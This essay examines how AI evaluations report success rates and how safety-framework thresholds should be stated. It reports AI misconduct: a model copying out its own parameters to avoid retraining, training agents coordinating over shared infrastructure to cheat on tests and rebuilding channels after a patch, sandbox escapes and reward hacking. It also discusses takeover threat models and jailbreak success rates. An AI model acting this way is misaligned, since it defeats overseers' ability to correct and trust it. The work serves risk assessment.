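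In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties a critical try to the first time that AI systems have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could take over if they tried. He distinguishes one system that could take over alone from several systems that would have to coordinate, or would succeed because they all happened to seek power over the same period. He thinks people could plausibly prevent any single system from ever having this advantage, and that they should try to. He thinks the cases with several systems would be harder to avoid if very capable systems do much of the world's work.

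His analysis implies that people can influence how likely a failed attempt is to expose the plan. If ten systems had to act together, each failed attempt to recruit another system could reveal it. This protection is weaker if the systems are copies of one model and reason alike.

### What a failed attempt would cost the AI

The AI system would also be attempting a takeover for the first time. It can practice some parts in private, such as finding a software flaw, but it can't test how governments and companies would respond. If it fails, people may shut it down, retrain it or tighten control over every system like it. Because a single success could be permanent, people may have to stop every attempt. If 100 such systems each made one independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

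Whether the system acts when it is likely to fail depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. If it expects its chances to improve, it does better to stay quiet, and people get no warning. If it expects developers to replace or retrain it soon, it may gain little by waiting and could act anyway, and an early failure would be useful to people.

Some evidence suggests that models may make early attempts under pressure. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own parameters in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The set-up was artificial and the model was an older one, and AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests.

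An early failure helps only if people respond to it. According to one timeline relayed by CSIS, weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models in training received tasks that were accidentally impossible and used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. They were trying to cheat on tests, not take over, but the episode shows that attempts can continue after one is exposed.

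The campaign formula gives a sense of how much this response matters. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 1% chance overall if its first failure ends the series, about 9% if one failure in ten leads people to stop it, and about 50% if one in 100 does. The formula covers only one system. A developer that stops its model after a failed attempt leaves its competitors' models running, some of which may have the same flaw.

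## Which success measures published evaluations report

Developers' system cards include many of the test results that inform release decisions, and outside evaluators publish their own. Documents from late 2025 to December 2026 report averages, best-of-k scores, runs of consecutive successes, costs and expert ratings. To apply any of these to a threat model, a reader needs to know how many attempts went into the figure and which attackers could make that many.

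### Averages

AISI publishes average success rates on its cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest group and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 averaged 52.4%. These averages help compare models, but without per-task results they don't show how much retrying would help.

Partial credit makes an average harder to interpret. In a Firefox test from the Mythos Preview system card, which hugobowne summarises in *Section 3*, Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes in the part of the browser that runs websites' code and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with five trials per group. A trial scored 1 for full control over what code runs, 0.5 for partial progress such as a controlled crash, and 0 for no progress. An average of 4% over 250 trials could mean ten working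 attacks, or 20 trials with partial progress and no working attacks, so a reader needs the number of trials at each score.

How to compare two averages also depends on who will use the result. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 therefore missed about 342 flaws and Mythos 5.2 about 190, a difference that matters a lot to a software maker who wants to find them all before release but very little to an attacker who needs only one. Because the flaws are public, some may also have been described in the models' training data. Gekker and colleagues warn that a test of this kind can measure memory instead of research skill.

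### Tasks solved at least once

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* counts the challenges the model solved at least once. The model solved 19 of 197 in one set, 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, and all 22 medium and hard challenges in a third set. This measure suits an attacker who can discard failures. Irregular also reports that the model found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. An attacker can do much of that work in private.

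The count of solved challenges is harder to use without the number of attempts. Ten straight failures on one of the 178 unsolved challenges would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and a hundred straight failures with a rate of up to 3%. A challenge solved once in ten attempts counts the same as one solved every time. If the seven long scenarios represent intrusions into guarded networks, a real attacker might get only one attempt at each, and the count would overstate the danger.

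Irregular assessed GPT-5 in 2025 and concluded that the model fell short of being "a dependable offensive security tool". That is a much stricter standard than solving a task once, but the required success rate is unclear from the word "dependable".

The most useful format gives results for several values of k, the number of attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* cites an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan, an AI security company, attacked the model with software that adapts its attacks as it goes. In coding environments, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

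Applying the best-of-k formula to the first figure alone predicts 38% success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The first prediction is close and the second is far too high, as you would expect when some attacks are much harder than others. The share of attacks that failed fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37.0% after a hundred. If it fell by the same factor again, roughly 79% would succeed within 1,000 attempts.

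### Whether cost figures have caught on

Published evaluations usually leave out costs, but Irregular names two exceptions. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave the success rate on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws, along with the average cost of a trial and of a successful trial, from which a reader can calculate the expected cost per success. In an update to the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI directly reported the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

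Later publications have only partly continued this. The CyberGym chart in the Mythos Preview card shows a single score for each model, 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Opus 4.6, with no cost. Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all the cyber tests it reports, but gives neither rates nor costs. It summarises the cyber results for Mythos 5.1 in the same way. Irregular's headline results for GPT-5.6 Sol are counts of solved challenges.

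Anthropic published the cost of using Mythos Preview to search for flaws, and AISI estimated a median cost of $168 for each successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. AISI's median is a fair measure of what a success costs only because every completed run succeeded, so there were no failed runs to pay for.

### Rates of unsanctioned behaviour

When the rare failure is itself the harm, an average rate is the right kind of measure, provided the reader can multiply it by exposure. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

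The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but an agent that met 100 such situations would still have a 96% chance of going out of bounds at least once. An ordinary office agent would meet far fewer, since Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the model. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall could therefore come from the model recognising the tests.

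Outside evaluators publish similar rates. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes Gray Swan's tests of reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. The rate across 25 scenarios was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One failure in 25 runs would give a rate of 4%, so Gray Swan must have repeated the scenarios or given partial scores. Repetition reduces the role of luck but doesn't add new situations, and a deployed agent will meet many more than 25.

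Gray Swan also lists a 2.3% success rate for attacks that try to change the behaviour of Google's Gemini 4 Argon through instructions in the prompt. This is lower than the 4.7% for Opus 4.5, but the two rates are comparable only if the attacks and the number of attempts were the same. If every attack had a 2.3% chance of success per attempt, about 90% would succeed within a hundred attempts.

### Expert ratings in biology

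For biological weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on expert judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of an exercise that gave expert teams 16 hours to work on a task with Mythos 5.2. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

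No team so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Because this best-of-k result reflects the best plan any team has produced, it suits a claim that the model isn't dangerous yet, though the claim is stronger if many teams have tried. Anthropic also cites poor dependability, writing that the model has "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", which matter most to a user who can't spot them.

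The table summarises nine of these evaluations.

| Evaluation | Risk | Measure | Size of the test | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 | Cyber | Success rate and cost per trial | A large set of known flaws | Good for private work |
| Firefox attacks, Mythos Preview | Cyber | Graded score | 50 groups, 5 trials each | Good for private work if the grades are separate |
| Known flaws, Mythos 5.2 | Cyber | Share found | 1,829 flaws | Better for software makers than for attackers |
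| Challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Solved at least once | 230 challenges | Good for private work, poor for guarded networks |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber | All runs, and median cost | 12 runs | Good for unwatched networks only |
| Gray Swan's attacks on Opus 4.5 | Manipulation of the model | Best-of-k | k = 1, 10 and 100 | Good, since the reader can choose k |
| Weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 | Unsanctioned action | Average rate | Over 1,800 scenarios | Good if the reader knows the exposure |
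| Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra | Unsanctioned action | Average rate | 25 scenarios | Right measure, few situations |
| Expert exercise, Mythos 5.2 | Biological weapons | Best rating and time saved | 16 participants per scenario | Good for ruling danger out |

None of these scores depends on whether anyone would have noticed a failed attempt, and neither do RepliBench's best-of-ten results for autonomous replication. Irregular's evasion tests of GPT-6 Astra come closest to measuring this, but they score stealth separately from the rest of the attack.

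Evaluators also tend to switch off the safeguards, so their results show what an attacker could do with an unfiltered model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that its results don't describe the models as the public can use them, and Irregular says the same about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models could reach comparable cyber skills in 2027. Anyone could then retry privately, and tests without safeguards would describe the public's access much better.

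### Thresholds that say what a model "can" do

Developers compare these results with the thresholds in their safety frameworks, which specify the abilities that call for stronger safeguards. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 frameworks. They checked whether each one stated a risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm the company will accept, and whether it set measurable danger thresholds, each paired with a standard that the safeguards must then meet.

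Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also scored a composite of the best practice any company had on each criterion. It scored 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of their four categories, so a company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would still have large gaps.

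The companies have since revised their frameworks, but their main labels still describe abilities rather than success rates. Anthropic distinguishes CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns new ones. It judged that Opus 5.5 has CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities, partly because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts. That reasoning is about dependability, but Anthropic does not state what success rate would make the model dependable enough.

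OpenAI has capability levels called High and Critical. In August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. By November, it had concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol meet the Critical threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard that suits scenarios in which one success is enough. Neither statement specifies how often an attack has to work.

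The word "can" causes trouble when successes are rare, because whether a developer sees one then depends on how many runs it pays for.

In a scenario where an employee attacks critical infrastructure, Gekker and colleagues suggest treating an AI system as dangerous if its code can move through the network and do damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. Stating a frequency makes the threshold easier to test, but the evaluator still has to decide how many tries the employee gets.

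They also want experts to be able to agree on whether a result has crossed the threshold, and to settle disputes about its meaning before the test. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but thinks its biology threshold fails on this point, and he asks what higher number would have triggered it.

Outsiders can check a numeric threshold more easily than a vague one such as "significant" acceleration. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is whether AI has doubled the pace of its development for a sustained period. thezvi disputes Anthropic's conclusion on Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three times. The estimate concerns a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

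Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to sorting threats by the cost of failure. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats from Anthropic's models separately. Its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, concerns their chance of acting unnoticed. But it expresses its conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated", which readers could take to mean very different probabilities.

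The wording also has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company ignored a threshold if it is unclear what success rate crosses it.

### The case for a single number

Evaluators have good reasons to publish one average or a best-of-k score with a fixed k. Using the same procedure makes scores easy to compare across models, and changing k for each threat model would make progress harder to see.

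Repeated runs are also expensive. Irregular paid $40.18 per run on its network task. At that price, 30 runs of each of the 197 challenges in its largest set for GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $237,000, while ten runs of each would cost about $79,000.

A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe should use the most generous success measure, with a large k. An attacker who has to succeed on the first try, on every try, or without being noticed can't do better than one who may discard every failure. If a model never succeeds in many well-designed attempts, the result is therefore reassuring about all of these attackers, within the limits of the rule of three.

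That argument loses its force once models start to succeed. A best-of-30 score of 100% shows that the model can succeed, but not whether an attacker would need 25 private attempts or get in on the first. Brooker complains that a best-of-k score makes an unreliable tool look good, while Irregular complains that a low average makes an affordable attack look unlikely. Publishing the results used to calculate the scores would address both complaints.

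OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of its tests under the threshold they inform, such as High biological or Critical cybersecurity abilities, so readers can see which decision a test serves. It would be more useful if it also named the attacker and the number of tries that each threshold assumes.

### What a reader would need

For each task, a report would need to include:

- the number of runs and the number that succeeded, with partial successes separate
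- the limit on each run and the total cost of all runs, including the failures
- the starting position, the tools and whether the safeguards were on
- how many runs raised an alert, when the first alert came and whether anyone stopped the attack
- the scenario that the test represents, with the number of attempts it allows

Suppose a model attacks a simulated network 20 times, at a total cost of $600, and succeeds four times. The security team notices 12 of the 16 failures and one of the four successes, and would shut out a real attacker each time it noticed an attempt. A reader could use these results to calculate a figure for each of four attackers.

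| Attacker | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has a private copy and five tries | Best-of-five | 72% |
| Has a private copy and keeps paying until it works | Expected cost per success | $150 |
| Wants to sabotage one guarded network and retries until caught | Campaign success | 25% |
| Wants to spy on one guarded network without anyone noticing | Unnoticed campaign success | 19% |

With only 20 runs, the true success rate could be from about 6% to 44%, so the expected cost per success could be from about $70 to $520. Readers can calculate these ranges only because the report gives the numbers of runs and successes.

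Gekker and colleagues suggest that evaluators can also build an attacker's limits into a test, for example by capping the number of attempts. The score then needs less conversion, but it applies only to attackers with that limit. Publishing the counts from an uncapped test lets readers still do the other calculations.

Developers could publish counts of successes and runs without revealing dangerous details by labeling tasks by number and general type. This would take little extra work, because evaluators must already have those counts to calculate an average. Data on alerts is much harder to get, because it requires many runs against defenders who watch and respond.
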